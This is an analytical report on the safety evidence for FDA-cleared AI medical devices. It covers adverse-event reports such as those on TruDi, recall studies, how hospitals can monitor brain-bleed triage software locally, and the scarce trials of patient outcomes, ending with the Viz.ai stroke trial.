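A later Reuters article, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026), identified at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 on devices that appear on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of them mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The rest could concern anything from a broken cable to a user's mistake. One of the few that clearly attributed a problem to the AI was a June 2025 report that Sonio Detect, which analyzes prenatal ultrasound images,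 was labeling fetal structures as the wrong body parts. It didn't mention any harm to a patient, and Sonio Detect's owner, Samsung Medison, said the report did not indicate a safety issue.

Companies may also dispute reports about their devices. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters it had reviewed all 16 and found that the device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the other reports to data display problems, but declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case.

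### The TruDi Navigation System

The most serious case Reuters describes involves TruDi, a device that shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. TruDi had been on sale for about three years when Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the device.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | About three years | About four years, to late 2025 |
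| Reports to the FDA | 7 malfunctions and 1 injury | At least 100 malfunctions and adverse events |
| Average per year | About 3 | About 25 |

The reports from late 2021 through November 2025 describe injuries to at least 10 people. Fluid from around the brain leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery. Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi had given surgeons the wrong location for their instruments.

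Both stroke patients sued. Erin Ralph had surgery in Fort Worth, Texas, in June 2022 to widen a sinus opening with a small balloon. Her lawsuit alleges that TruDi misdirected the surgeon, who injured a carotid artery, one of the main vessels supplying the brain. She spent five days in intensive care, and doctors removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. Donna Fernihough had a stroke on the day of a similar operation in May 2023. Her lawsuit claims that Acclarent rushed the AI to market and set a goal of only 80 percent accuracy for some of it. It also claims that the surgeon had warned the company of unresolved problems. Reuters couldn't verify these allegations.

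Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits and says it distributed TruDi but didn't design or make it. Johnson & Johnson referred questions to Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024. Integra said the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system or its AI and the alleged injuries.

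The roughly eightfold or ninefold rise in reports is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the AI made TruDi more dangerous. Nobody has published the number of operations in each period. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation would have stayed about the same. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt people to report events they would otherwise have ignored. The two strokes aren't independent evidence, because the same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations.

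It is also unclear whether the AI contributed to the alleged failures. Acclarent said the AI recognizes parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses, but most of the injury reports allege that the system showed instruments in the wrong place. The new software might have interfered with instrument tracking, an older part of the system could have been at fault, or there might have been no fault. To find out, investigators would need to know whether the surgeon was using the AI features and have the software version and system logs for each operation. MAUDE doesn't provide this information, and a protective order keeps some of the evidence in the lawsuits from the public.

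Even before the cause is settled, a hospital that owns a TruDi can ask Integra how many operations surgeons have performed with each software version and how many location errors the company knows of.

### How many devices have been recalled

Three research teams have counted recalls of devices on the FDA's AI list:

| Study | Devices authorized through | Recalls counted through | Devices recalled | Share |
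|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2023 | November 3, 2024 | 40 of 691 | 5.8% |
| Ren and colleagues | August 2024 | August 31, 2024 | 43 of 903 | 4.8% |
| Lee and colleagues | August 2024 | Late November 2024 | 60 of 950 | 6.3% |

Ren and colleagues report the lowest figure, partly because they stopped counting recalls and authorizations on the same day, so their newest devices had almost no time to develop a problem. The other two teams both searched in November 2024. Lee and colleagues had 259 more devices than Lin and colleagues and found 20 more with recalls, which would be nearly 8 percent of the additional devices. That is surprisingly high for mostly newer devices. Newer devices may have failed sooner, or the teams may have matched recalls to devices differently.

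The most useful recall figures account for how long devices have been on the market. Lee and colleagues estimate that 3.4 percent of devices had a recall within one year of clearance, 6.5 percent within three years and 8.2 percent within five.

The 60 devices in the same study had 182 recall events, with a recall of three devices counted as three events. Of these events, 79 (43 percent) came within a year of clearance, about double the share in an earlier study of 510(k) devices in general. Reuters described this as about twice the "recall rate" of other devices, a phrase readers could easily take to mean the share of devices recalled.

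Even the doubling may be due largely to the age of the devices. If recalls came at a steady pace, the first year would account for 10 percent of recalls among devices followed for ten years, and 50 percent among devices followed for two. About half of the devices in the study by Lee and colleagues had been on the market for less than three years, while the earlier study covered 2008 through 2017. Without a comparison that follows both groups for the same length of time, these figures don't show that companies recall AI-enabled devices more often than other devices.

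Most of the recalls do not clearly involve a model that made bad predictions. Lin and colleagues attributed 85 of 113 recalls to software, but some of these were for missing scans or systems that were slow to start. One device accounted for 27 of the 113, with problems that included underestimating radiation doses. Other recalls concerned hardware, including one for a lubricating grease that caused false marks on head images. The study gives examples for each of its 40 recalled devices, and only one example describes software whose sensitivity was too low.

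Devices are often recalled without an earlier adverse event report. Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and a collection of safety notices from 18 European countries through August 2024, and found no report in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Some of the reports on the other 21 may have come after the recall. Lin and colleagues found no adverse event reports for 26 of their 40 recalled devices. In Lin's data, devices with reports were much more likely to have a recall (14 of 36, compared with 26 of 655 without reports), so a buyer should take reports seriously, but finding none is only weak evidence that a device is safe.

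### Do devices without clinical studies have more recalls?

Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for other devices (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 4.7). The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies as for those from private companies (95 percent confidence interval, 2.4 to 14.6). The researchers adjusted each estimate for the other factor, as well as for medical specialty and whether the FDA had cleared the device before 2020.

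Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for sales, which could explain much of the difference between public and private companies. Suppose a fault shows up at 1 percent of installations each year. A company with 50 installations has about a 40 percent chance of hearing about it within a year, while a company with 500 has a 99 percent chance. The larger company would have more recalls even if its product were no worse. Public companies made 53 percent of the devices in the study but 98.7 percent of the recalled units, which suggests that they sell far more. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch products too quickly, which is possible, but they didn't test this.

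Hardware is another likely explanation. Ren and colleagues give recall rates for several groups:

| Group | Devices | Recalled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Unclear whether there was a study | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |
| Stand-alone software | 664 | 14 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 | 12.1% |

A scanner has more parts that can fail than a program does, and its maker often relies on laboratory tests instead of a clinical study. Devices without studies could therefore have more recalls simply because more of them contain hardware. Suppose that half of the 398 devices without a reported study contained hardware, compared with 8 percent of the 505 with one. If studies made no difference, the recall rates would be about 7.1 and 2.9 percent, close to the actual rates of 7.5 and 2.6 percent.

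That split is invented, but Ren and colleagues also built a statistical model that accounts for hardware and other characteristics, and the gap is much smaller in that model. For a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year is 3.7 percent (range 1.2 to 12.7) if the maker reported a clinical study and 4.9 percent (range 1.6 to 16.8) if it did none. The two ranges overlap almost entirely.

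The paper's main conclusion is about devices for which it was unclear whether a study had been done. Their hazard ratio was 1.39, so at any given time their estimated risk of a first recall was 39 percent higher than that of devices with a study. But the 95 percent interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the true risk could be somewhat lower or more than three times as high. Ren and colleagues counted a characteristic as raising the risk if the estimated probability that it did was at least 80 percent, which is a lenient standard. The evidence linking hardware to recalls is much stronger, with a hazard ratio of 4.45 and an interval of 1.92 to 10.66.

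The model could also understate the value of a clinical study. It shrinks weak effects toward zero, which is sensible with only 43 recalled devices but can hide a real difference. It also adjusts for the problems that users and companies reported. If poor testing leads to more problems that then lead to recalls, this adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers were looking for.

Ren and colleagues also state that problems with how people used the devices most often triggered recalls, but their data show only that 12 of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem also had a recall. The recall could have been for something else.

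The two studies make it plausible that poorly tested devices are recalled more often, but neither shows that a clinical study would have prevented the recalls. A buyer comparing two triage programs therefore can't infer that the one with a published study is a third as likely to be recalled. The published study is still valuable because it shows how often the software was wrong.

### Should clearances expire?

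Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could require prospective testing before clearance, or issue clearances that expire after a set time unless the company provides confirming data. A 510(k) clearance currently does not expire.

With a time limit on authorization, patients could get a new device early and the company would still have a strong reason to finish its study. The maker of ProScan, the capsule endoscopy software, had to run a study after its product went on sale, but it could still be enrolling patients more than three years later. It would probably have moved faster if it had stood to lose its authorization. A deadline would also help with errors that nobody reports, because the company would have to look for them.

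But the evidence gives little reason to expect a time limit to prevent recalls. A study of diagnostic accuracy wouldn't have found the lubricating grease and might not have found the missing scans. It could also come too late, because if companies had two years to provide data, many of the early recalls that worry Lee and colleagues would happen before the deadline.

Letting clearances expire could also cause harm. If the clearance for a scanner's reconstruction software lapsed, the hospital couldn't easily replace the scanner. Doctors may also rely on a program that works well but whose maker ran out of money for the study. Small companies would have the most trouble paying for it, although public companies account for nearly all the recalled units. The FDA would also have to decide what happens to newer devices that used the lapsed one as their predicate, and Congress would probably have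 to change the law.

The agency would also need more reviewers, because each device would come back for a second decision. Five current and former FDA scientists told Reuters the agency was already struggling to keep up. About 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one key unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025. The health department says the FDA holds AI-enabled devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product and is still recruiting.

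A narrower rule would avoid some of these problems. The FDA could set a deadline only for software that makes a specific diagnostic claim and has no supporting clinical study. If a company missed the deadline, the FDA could restrict new sales instead of making hospitals switch the software off. This would exempt most scanners and focus on the products whose accuracy data would be most useful to hospitals.

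Babic and colleagues propose a different remedy, in which manufacturers would update the FDA every three months on changes in their training data, the conditions in which hospitals use the device, and its performance. Such updates could reveal a gradual loss of accuracy that no single report would show. But to measure accuracy, a company needs to know which patients had the disease, and that information is in the hospitals' records.

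## Checking a cleared device in the hospital that uses it

A hospital can use its patients' records to measure how accurate a device is on its own scanners and patients, which may differ from those in the company's tests.

### Why accuracy changes after clearance

Most cleared models are locked, but the scans they analyze change. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and health care infrastructure among the things that can change, and calls such changes drift. Delfino and colleagues explain that AI methods for imaging rely on new scans resembling the training data, and can fail when they don't.

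A new CT scanner may produce images with a different texture. If a hospital opens a neurosurgery unit, more of its scans will show the after-effects of recent operations, which can look like a fresh bleed. If emergency doctors start scanning people with milder head injuries, the bleeds will tend to be smaller and rarer, which can lower sensitivity and positive predictive value.

Some failures have nothing to do with the model. The American College of Radiology (2025), replying to the FDA's request, points out that scanners, protocols and the names of exams and image series change constantly. Suppose a technician renames the standard head scan, and the hospital's network stops sending it to the triage software because it selects scans by name. The radiologist sees no flag, just as if the software had checked the scan and found it normal.

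### Brain-bleed software in routine use

*Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* compared AI software with trainee radiologists on 2,153 emergency head CTs. The reference standard was the attending (senior) radiologist's diagnosis.

| | AI software (95 percent interval) | Residents (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84.0% (79.7–87.5) | 96.4% (93.8–97.9) |
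| Specificity | 94.4% (93.2–95.4) | 99.6% (99.1–99.8) |
| Positive predictive value | 73.2% (68.5–77.4) | 97.6% (95.2–98.8) |

By these percentages, about 332 of the scans showed a bleed. The software missed about 53 of them and raised about 102 false alarms, while the residents missed about 12 and raised about 8. If the attendings saw the residents' reports before making their own diagnoses, the comparison is somewhat biased toward the residents, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

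The software's sensitivity also depended on why the doctor had ordered the scan. It was 80.6 percent for scans ordered for hemorrhage, 94.1 percent for ischemia (a blocked blood supply) and 93.3 percent for other problems in the head. By these figures, about three-quarters of the bleeds were in scans ordered for hemorrhage. If only a quarter had been, the software's overall sensitivity would have been about 90 percent.

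A result like this doesn't necessarily contradict a company's public summary. If Scaida scored 84.0 percent on as many bleeds, the confidence interval would largely overlap the 81.1 to 90.8 percent interval in its own summary. A hospital comparing a published study with a summary should also check that both cover the same product and version.

Results vary widely in other studies of brain-bleed software. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* found sensitivities from 68 to 100 percent and specificities from 83 to 100 percent. Prospective studies had worse results than retrospective ones for tools such as RAPID ICH and e-ASPECTS. One study in the review, by Del Gaizo and colleagues, reported many false positives, and the software failed to process 5.5 percent of the scans with a bleed. Those scans should count as missed bleeds, so if a program finds 90 percent of the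 bleeds in the scans it does process, its overall sensitivity is only 85 percent. Another study, by Savage and colleagues, tested software prospectively and found no improvement in detection or turnaround time.

Some results have held up in daily work. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a prospective study at several centers, compared three AI services on ordinary emergency scans, including some with image artifacts or the after-effects of surgery. Earlier studies under real clinical conditions had found sensitivities of 92 to 98.1 percent and specificities of 89.7 to 96 percent, and the three services' results fell within those ranges. The most sensitive service raised significantly more false alarms than the other two, so a hospital with few radiologists on duty might reasonably prefer one of the others.

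*Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* pooled 51 studies and found a sensitivity of 94.5 percent and a specificity of 95.3 percent. Sensitivity was almost identical on private and public datasets (94.4 and 94.5 percent), which is some evidence that these models can work on unfamiliar scans. However, the analysis wasn't limited to software in routine use, and a hospital can't determine from an average whether its own product will find 94 percent of bleeds or only 84 percent.

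### A local check in five steps

The American College of Radiology describes hospitals that introduce software over roughly three to six months. They first test it on cases with known answers, then try it on a limited scale with everyday patients, and only then release it to everyone. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?*, a framework for radiology departments, recommends much the same sequence. A hospital could organize its own check like this:

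1. Run the software silently on live scans, with its output hidden (shadow deployment). This reveals scans that never reach the software, results that arrive too late and the false-alarm rate. It also gives the hospital radiologists' readings that the software hasn't influenced.
2. Compare the output with reference readings. The final radiology report is a convenient first reference. A second radiologist should read every scan on which the software and the report disagree, and a random sample of those on which they agree.
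3. Break down the results by scanner, reason for the scan, type of patient and time of day. The difference between 80.6 and 94.1 percent in the resident study would have been invisible in an overall figure.
4. Decide before launch what would make the hospital stop using the software, and who has the authority to switch it off.
5. Repeat the check after an update, a new scanner or protocol, or a change in patients, such as after the hospital acquires a clinic.

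The second step tends to overestimate the software's sensitivity slightly, because it can leave out bleeds that both the software and the radiologist missed. Suppose 6,900 scans include 138 bleeds. The software finds 120 of them, and both it and the radiologist miss 5. Because the software and the report agree on those 5, nobody reviews them unless they are in the random sample, and a sample of 300 would probably contain none. The hospital would then calculate a sensitivity of 120 out of 133, or 90 percent, when the true figure is 87 percent.

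For the fourth step, a simple rule might be to suspend the software if it misses 10 or more bleeds in a batch of 50 consecutive ones that the hospital reviews. If the software's true sensitivity is 90 percent, a batch has only about a 2 percent chance of triggering the rule. The chance is about 84 percent if sensitivity has fallen to 75 percent, but only about 56 percent if it has fallen to 80 percent. Hospitals also need limits for delays and missing output, which they can detect much sooner. When the software crosses a limit, the American College of Radiology suggests notifying the vendor, auditing a sample of cases and, if patients may be at risk, suspending the software or returning to an earlier version. The hospital should then monitor the repaired software for a while before fully restoring it.

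After an update, the most informative test is to run both versions on the same scans, as IMVARIA did with Fibresolve. At the University Hospital of Würzburg in Germany, Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues ran the original and current versions of a prototype on 2,960 head CTs from 2020 to 2022, of which 10.5 percent showed a bleed (*Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, 2026). A hospital can save a smaller set of its own scans for this test. It should not share that set with the vendor, since some vendors have agreements to train future versions on their customers' images and reports.

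The American College of Radiology has made local testing and monitoring part of a formal standard, the *ACR SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence*. It advises imaging practices, among other things, to set up a governance group with clinical, technical and compliance leaders, and to keep an inventory of every AI tool, its version and its intended use. The inventory matters because a hospital that doesn't know when a version changed can't connect the change to a rise in missed bleeds.

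### How many scans the check needs

The number of positive cases needed to estimate sensitivity is approximately:

n = z² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected sensitivity, d is the margin of error and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. For a sensitivity near 90 percent and a margin of five percentage points, n is 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or about 138 positive scans. If only 2 percent of scans are positive, the hospital needs about 6,900 scans to find that many.

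| Margin of error | Positive cases | Scans if 10 percent are positive | Scans if 2 percent are positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 35 | 350 | 1,750 |
| 5 points | 138 | 1,380 | 6,900 |
| 3 points | 384 | 3,840 | 19,200 |

A hospital that performs 20 head CTs a day would take almost a year to reach 6,900 scans. Comparing groups of patients takes even more cases. A hospital needs about 94 bleeds in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as 80.6 versus 94.1 percent.

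Sensitivity depends only on positive cases, so the hospital can search its archive for 138 confirmed bleeds instead of waiting for new ones. Another 138 scans without a bleed would give a similarly precise specificity if that is also near 90 percent. The hospital can then calculate the positive predictive value from these two results and its own rate of bleeds. It needs 276 scans instead of 6,900, which one or two radiologists could manage.

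The shortcut makes the test slightly easier, because the archive's labels include only the bleeds that someone recognized. Old scans may also come from a scanner that the hospital has since replaced. A test on stored scans can't show whether today's scans are reaching the software, so the hospital should still run the software silently for a period afterward.

### Small hospitals and registries

Suppose a small hospital performs 2,000 head CTs a year and finds bleeds on 2 percent of them, or 40 cases. It would need about three and a half years to collect 138. If the software finds 36 of the 40, its measured sensitivity is 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 77 to 96 percent. The hospital can't tell excellent software from mediocre software from one year's data, and the vendor may have updated the product before the second year ends.

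According to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), some hospitals, particularly in rural areas, also lack the staff or money to govern AI tools and keep measuring them, and many of these hospitals haven't adopted any.

Such a hospital can still run the checks that don't require many positive cases. Running the software silently for a few weeks will show whether every scan reaches it, how long results take and roughly how many false alarms to expect. To estimate sensitivity, the hospital can ask the vendor for results from hospitals with the same scanner model and similar patients, or test the software jointly with other hospitals in its network. If it can do neither, it should be especially reluctant to buy software whose misses no clinician would catch.

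Pooling data across hospitals solves much of the small-sample problem. Twenty hospitals that each see 40 bleeds a year would together have 800, enough to estimate a sensitivity near 90 percent to within about two percentage points.

The American College of Radiology runs a national registry, Assess-AI, for this purpose. It collects the software's output and version, technical details of the scan and the final radiology report, and measures how often the software and the report agree. Hospitals remove patients' identities before sending the data. Slides the college presented in 2024, since published by the FDA, describe comparing a hospital's results with national figures and with facilities of the same type, region or trauma level. If results worsen at one hospital but stay steady at others with the same version, the cause is probably local, such as a changed scanning protocol, whereas a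 decline at all of them after an update suggests a problem with the vendor's software.

The college told the FDA that 2,321 facilities were using ACR Connect, the software through which hospitals can join the Assess-AI registry. ACR Connect also supports other programs, so this figure isn't the number of hospitals in the registry.

Flaws in a registry's reference standard also affect its results. If radiologists accept the software's mistakes, their reports will agree with it, and the software will look more accurate than it is. The college acknowledges that automated comparisons can be flawed and wants experts to review the disagreements, but this review doesn't catch errors that the software and the radiologist share. Some output is also hard to check against a report. A radiologist rarely has time to repeat a complicated measurement by hand, and a prediction of future disease may take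 years to confirm. A hospital in the registry therefore still needs a second reader for some of its scans.

### Over-reliance and loss of skill

The American College of Radiology reports that how often radiologists override the software varies with the number of alerts, whether the alerts arrive in batches and whether it is night. It attributes this to fatigue and automation bias, based on observation in practice, and gives no figures.

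In the resident study, the residents found about 320 of the 332 bleeds in their own readings, and the software found about 279. If the residents had treated every unflagged scan as normal, they would have missed at least 41 more bleeds. Few radiologists would go that far, but one who only glances at unflagged scans takes the same risk on a smaller scale.

Relying on software isn't always harmful. Doctors who used the capsule endoscopy software ProScan probably relied on it heavily, yet they found lesions in more patients than doctors without it did. Reliance is most dangerous when the software misses things the clinician would normally see, as in the resident study.

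The percentage of results that radiologists accept is a poor measure of over-reliance, because 95 percent acceptance could mean that the software is very good or that radiologists have stopped checking it. The hospital can learn more by looking only at bleeds that the software missed. Suppose radiologists caught 48 of 53 such bleeds during silent running, when they couldn't see the output, but only 37 of 53 after launch. That drop, from 91 to 70 percent, would be unlikely to happen by chance. The hospital would need a second reader to find the bleeds that both the software and the radiologists missed. At the error rate in the resident study, it would also need more than 300 bleeds in each period to get 53 that the software missed.

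Clinicians may also become worse at reading scans without the software, which matters when it breaks down or the hospital stops using it. A hospital could test for this by having radiologists read a set of scans unaided before it introduces the software and a similar set a year later. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in their sensitivity from 95 to 90 percent, it would need about 435 scans with bleeds in each set. With 100 in each, sensitivity would have to fall to about 82 percent for the hospital to have the same chance of detecting the change. A single hospital is therefore likely to miss small losses of skill, and a registry that collects only readings made with the software can't detect them either.

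Because the loss is hard to measure, it makes sense to prevent it. Departments can schedule regular sessions without the software, particularly for residents, who might otherwise never learn to read an unmarked scan confidently. The American College of Radiology also recommends training staff in what to do when the software is unavailable.

### Who should do the monitoring

Manufacturers must report adverse events, recall faulty products and follow the FDA's quality system rules where these apply, as Delfino and colleagues explain. The FDA can order further surveillance of a class II or III device for several reasons, including that its failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. It can also require a study through special controls, as it did for ProScan.

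The reporting and recall duties mostly require a company to respond to problems it learns about. It may never learn about a gradual fall in sensitivity at one hospital, for the same reasons that wrong readings rarely become adverse event reports.

On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in ordinary use. It wanted to know which measures and data people relied on, what prompted them to investigate, and how clinicians' behavior affected the results. It was particularly interested in methods that hospitals already used on a large scale. The request proposed no new policy. The FDA received more than 100 comments, and MedTech Dive found that they divided largely according to who would have to do the work:

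| Group | What it wanted |
|---|---|
| American Hospital Association | Monitoring standards for vendors, stricter for riskier devices |
| American College of Surgeons | Monitoring by vendors, not by surgeons or other clinicians |
| AdvaMed (device makers) | Use of existing quality rules, with no duplicate requirements |
| Medical Device Manufacturers Association | Special monitoring only in special circumstances |
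| Patient advocates | Public reporting that includes extra visits, extra tests and distress |

Locking a model stops the model itself from changing, but it doesn't protect against problems caused by a new scanner, a different group of patients or a network that stops sending scans. For this reason, the industry's weakest argument is the Medical Device Manufacturers Association's claim that locked models may carry less risk and not need monitoring after sale. AdvaMed argues more convincingly that no single method suits every device. Monthly sensitivity figures, for example, would be useful for triage software but meaningless for a program that only sharpens images.

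Besides assigning the work to vendors, the American Hospital Association asked in its letter for standards on what to measure, which results should trigger a closer look and when to tell users. It also suggested that a company with a detailed monitoring plan should be able to cover more uses of its software in fewer 510(k)s. The FDA gave that idea little encouragement in its next major decision on radiology AI. It rejected Harrison.ai's petition in April 2026 and cited the limitations of monitoring after sale among its reasons, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

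The argument over responsibility resumed in the comments on the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper about generative AI. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups urged the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the FDA to put patient safety, clinician oversight and practical feasibility at the center of its rules. It warned that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful products. However, if the FDA counts clinician oversight as a safeguard, clinicians will still have to catch some of the errors.

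Monitoring costs money, so providers and developers both have a financial interest in who has to do it. The providers are right that a hospital can't inspect or repair a company's model. But if only developers had to monitor the devices, they would still depend on hospitals for the diagnoses.

In a workable division of responsibility, the company would pay for the monitoring, analyze the results across its customers and fix the product. The hospital would supply the diagnoses, watch for changes in its own scanners and patients, and keep the power to switch the software off. The American College of Radiology's proposal fits this arrangement. The college wants the FDA to count participation in a qualified registry toward a manufacturer's surveillance commitments, which would give companies a reason to support registries. The college runs a registry itself and would benefit from the change.

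For now, a hospital can settle much of this in its purchase contract by specifying who measures accuracy, how often, who pays for it and what happens when the results are poor. Leaving everything to the vendor would be unwise, because a plaintiff suing over a missed bleed could quote the college's practice parameter against a hospital that never tested its software. The parameter states that its standards don't themselves establish the legal standard of care, but it also cites a concurring opinion in a 2003 Arizona case that called such published guidelines "useful in determining the duty owed".

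## Finding out whether patients do better

A hospital that carefully tests its triage software on its own scans may learn that the software finds 90 percent of the bleeds. It still won't know whether its patients recover better. That depends on what doctors do after the software flags a scan, and on whether acting sooner makes a difference.

### From a correct flag to a better recovery

Suppose software like Scaida flags 87 of 100 bleeds. A radiologist would have opened 50 of those scans just as quickly without it, because no other scans were waiting. Of the other 37 flags, the radiologist notices 30 in time. Twenty of those 30 patients need only observation. The other 10 get treatment sooner, which prevents a death or disability in one of them. In this invented example, software with a sensitivity of 87 percent helps 1 in 100 patients with bleeds. It could also harm a patient whose scan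 waits behind false alarms.

At one hospital, stroke-detection software seems to have sped up radiologists' reports without helping patients. *Impact of an automated large vessel occlusion detection tool on clinical workflow* compared stroke patients before and after the hospital introduced RAPID LVO, which looks for clots blocking a large artery in the brain. Radiologists finished their reports in an average of 22 minutes instead of 31, but patients didn't get treatment any sooner. After adjustment for other differences, patients from before the software arrived left the hospital with milder stroke symptoms. Only 105 patients in the two periods received acute treatment, and they weren't randomly assigned, so this isn't good evidence that the software did harm.

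Finding more disease can also harm patients. Some small cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms. Diagnosing one is called overdiagnosis, and a patient who then has surgery for it faces the risks of treatment without the benefit. *FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) points out that software can detect or classify tumors better without improving treatment decisions, reducing complications or extending survival.

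### Three devices out of 1,357

The best-known figures on patient outcomes come from an August 2026 review by Lunde, Rawan Abulibdeh and four colleagues, which covered 1,357 devices authorized through December 5, 2025. They looked for trials of these devices on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public register of studies, and for published results.

| Evidence | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
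| A linked, registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the register | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| A patient outcome as the trial's primary endpoint | 3 | 0.2% |

A trial's primary endpoint is the main result it is designed to measure. The patient outcomes that the researchers accepted were deaths, major illness such as a stroke, hospital admissions, quality of life, ability to function and symptoms that affect daily life. In 28 of the 34 trials, the primary endpoint was accuracy or another indirect measure, and in three it was a process measure, such as efficiency.

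Most of the trials were small. Nine had fewer than 100 participants, and another 16 had between 100 and 500. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and only nine trials reported separate results for any group of patients. There were three trials for the 1,059 radiology devices and 12 for the 126 cardiovascular devices. The paper describes all 34 trials as prospective, but its table of study designs lists four as retrospective.

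The researchers found that three devices had a linked, registered trial with a patient outcome as its primary endpoint. AuntMinnie's news article *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* overstated this finding by reporting that only three devices had been tested on whether they improve patients' health. Other devices may have been tested in trials the search didn't find, and the three that were tested didn't necessarily improve outcomes.

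The article doesn't name the three devices, so identifying them requires going through the trial identifiers in its supplementary data. Lin and colleagues had also found three devices with patient outcomes, in a smaller set of public summaries, but the matching number is little confirmation unless the devices are the same.

### Why three is a minimum

Lunde and colleagues collected the trial numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages. A company writes its summary around the time of clearance, so the summary won't include a trial that a university starts two years later. The method can also miss trials of De Novo devices, whose records are separate. The researchers did search PubMed, a database of medical papers, for device names together with outcome terms, but counted only registered trials they could link to a device. They acknowledge that some FDA pages weren't available in full and that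 they didn't systematically look for unregistered studies.

An earlier count suggests that they missed a good deal. In 2024, researchers at the University of North Carolina and elsewhere reviewed 521 authorizations. According to MedTech Dive, the researchers found prospective testing for 148 devices, including 22 with randomized trials, which assign the software at random. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that another 226 had no published clinical validation data.

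Part of the gap between 148 and 34 comes from definitions, because the earlier team counted any test that used data collected after the study began. That difference can't explain the gap in randomized trials. The earlier team found 22, while Lunde and colleagues found at most 13 among more than twice as many devices, since they classify 62 percent of their 34 studies as observational.

A search that starts from FDA pages leaves out most of the AI research in the register. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 8,532 AI-related trials there. Many of them probably test software that the FDA never authorized, so the figure doesn't contradict the 34.

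The 1,357 is also a poor denominator because it includes successive versions of the same product, and software that only cleans up images, for which an outcome trial may make little sense. Among products that ought to have outcome evidence, the share that have it is probably higher than 0.2 percent, though nothing suggests that it is high.

The paper is less reliable on what has gone wrong so far. Neither of its two examples of high-profile failures is good evidence about clearance. Epic sold the first, the Epic Sepsis Model, without clearance. The second is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. The paper states that the FDA had cleared Watson, but it gives no submission number, and the two sources it cites are about how often Watson agreed with doctors. The statement is doubtful because advice to oncologists based on patients' records is the kind of software that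 Congress largely removed from the definition of a device in 2016. The agreement rates, 33 percent in Denmark and 12 percent for stomach cancer in China, also don't show whether Watson's recommendations or the doctors' were right when they differed.

### Stroke triage

Viz.ai's stroke software has one of the better trials. Like RAPID LVO, it looks for large clots on CT scans. It sends an alert to the whole stroke team's phones, and they can view the images and message each other in the same app. The treatment is thrombectomy, in which a doctor threads a tube through an artery and pulls the clot out, and it works better the sooner it starts.

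In *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested the software at four Houston-area hospitals from January 2021 to February 2022. The hospitals switched on the alerts one after another, in random order except that the academic center went last. This stepped-wedge design makes it easier to separate the effect of the software from that of other improvements in stroke care over the same months.

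| | Before the alerts (140 patients) | With the alerts (103 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to start of thrombectomy | 100 minutes | 88 minutes |
| Median time from scan to start of thrombectomy | 85 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Independent in daily life after 90 days | 32% | 42% |
| Died | 44 (31%) | 13 (13%) |

After adjustment for age, sex, stroke severity and hospital, treatment began 11.2 minutes sooner with the alerts (95 percent confidence interval, 4.2 to 18.2). The adjusted odds of independence were 1.3 times as high with the alerts, but the interval runs from 0.42 to 4.0, so the trial can't rule out a large benefit or a large harm.

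The 60 percent reduction in mortality is the trial's least reliable result. It is statistically significant, but 11 minutes is too little to explain it, and the researchers have no clear explanation. Fewer patients in the later group had blocked carotid arteries, which are especially dangerous, and the comparison of deaths wasn't adjusted for this or for the date of treatment.

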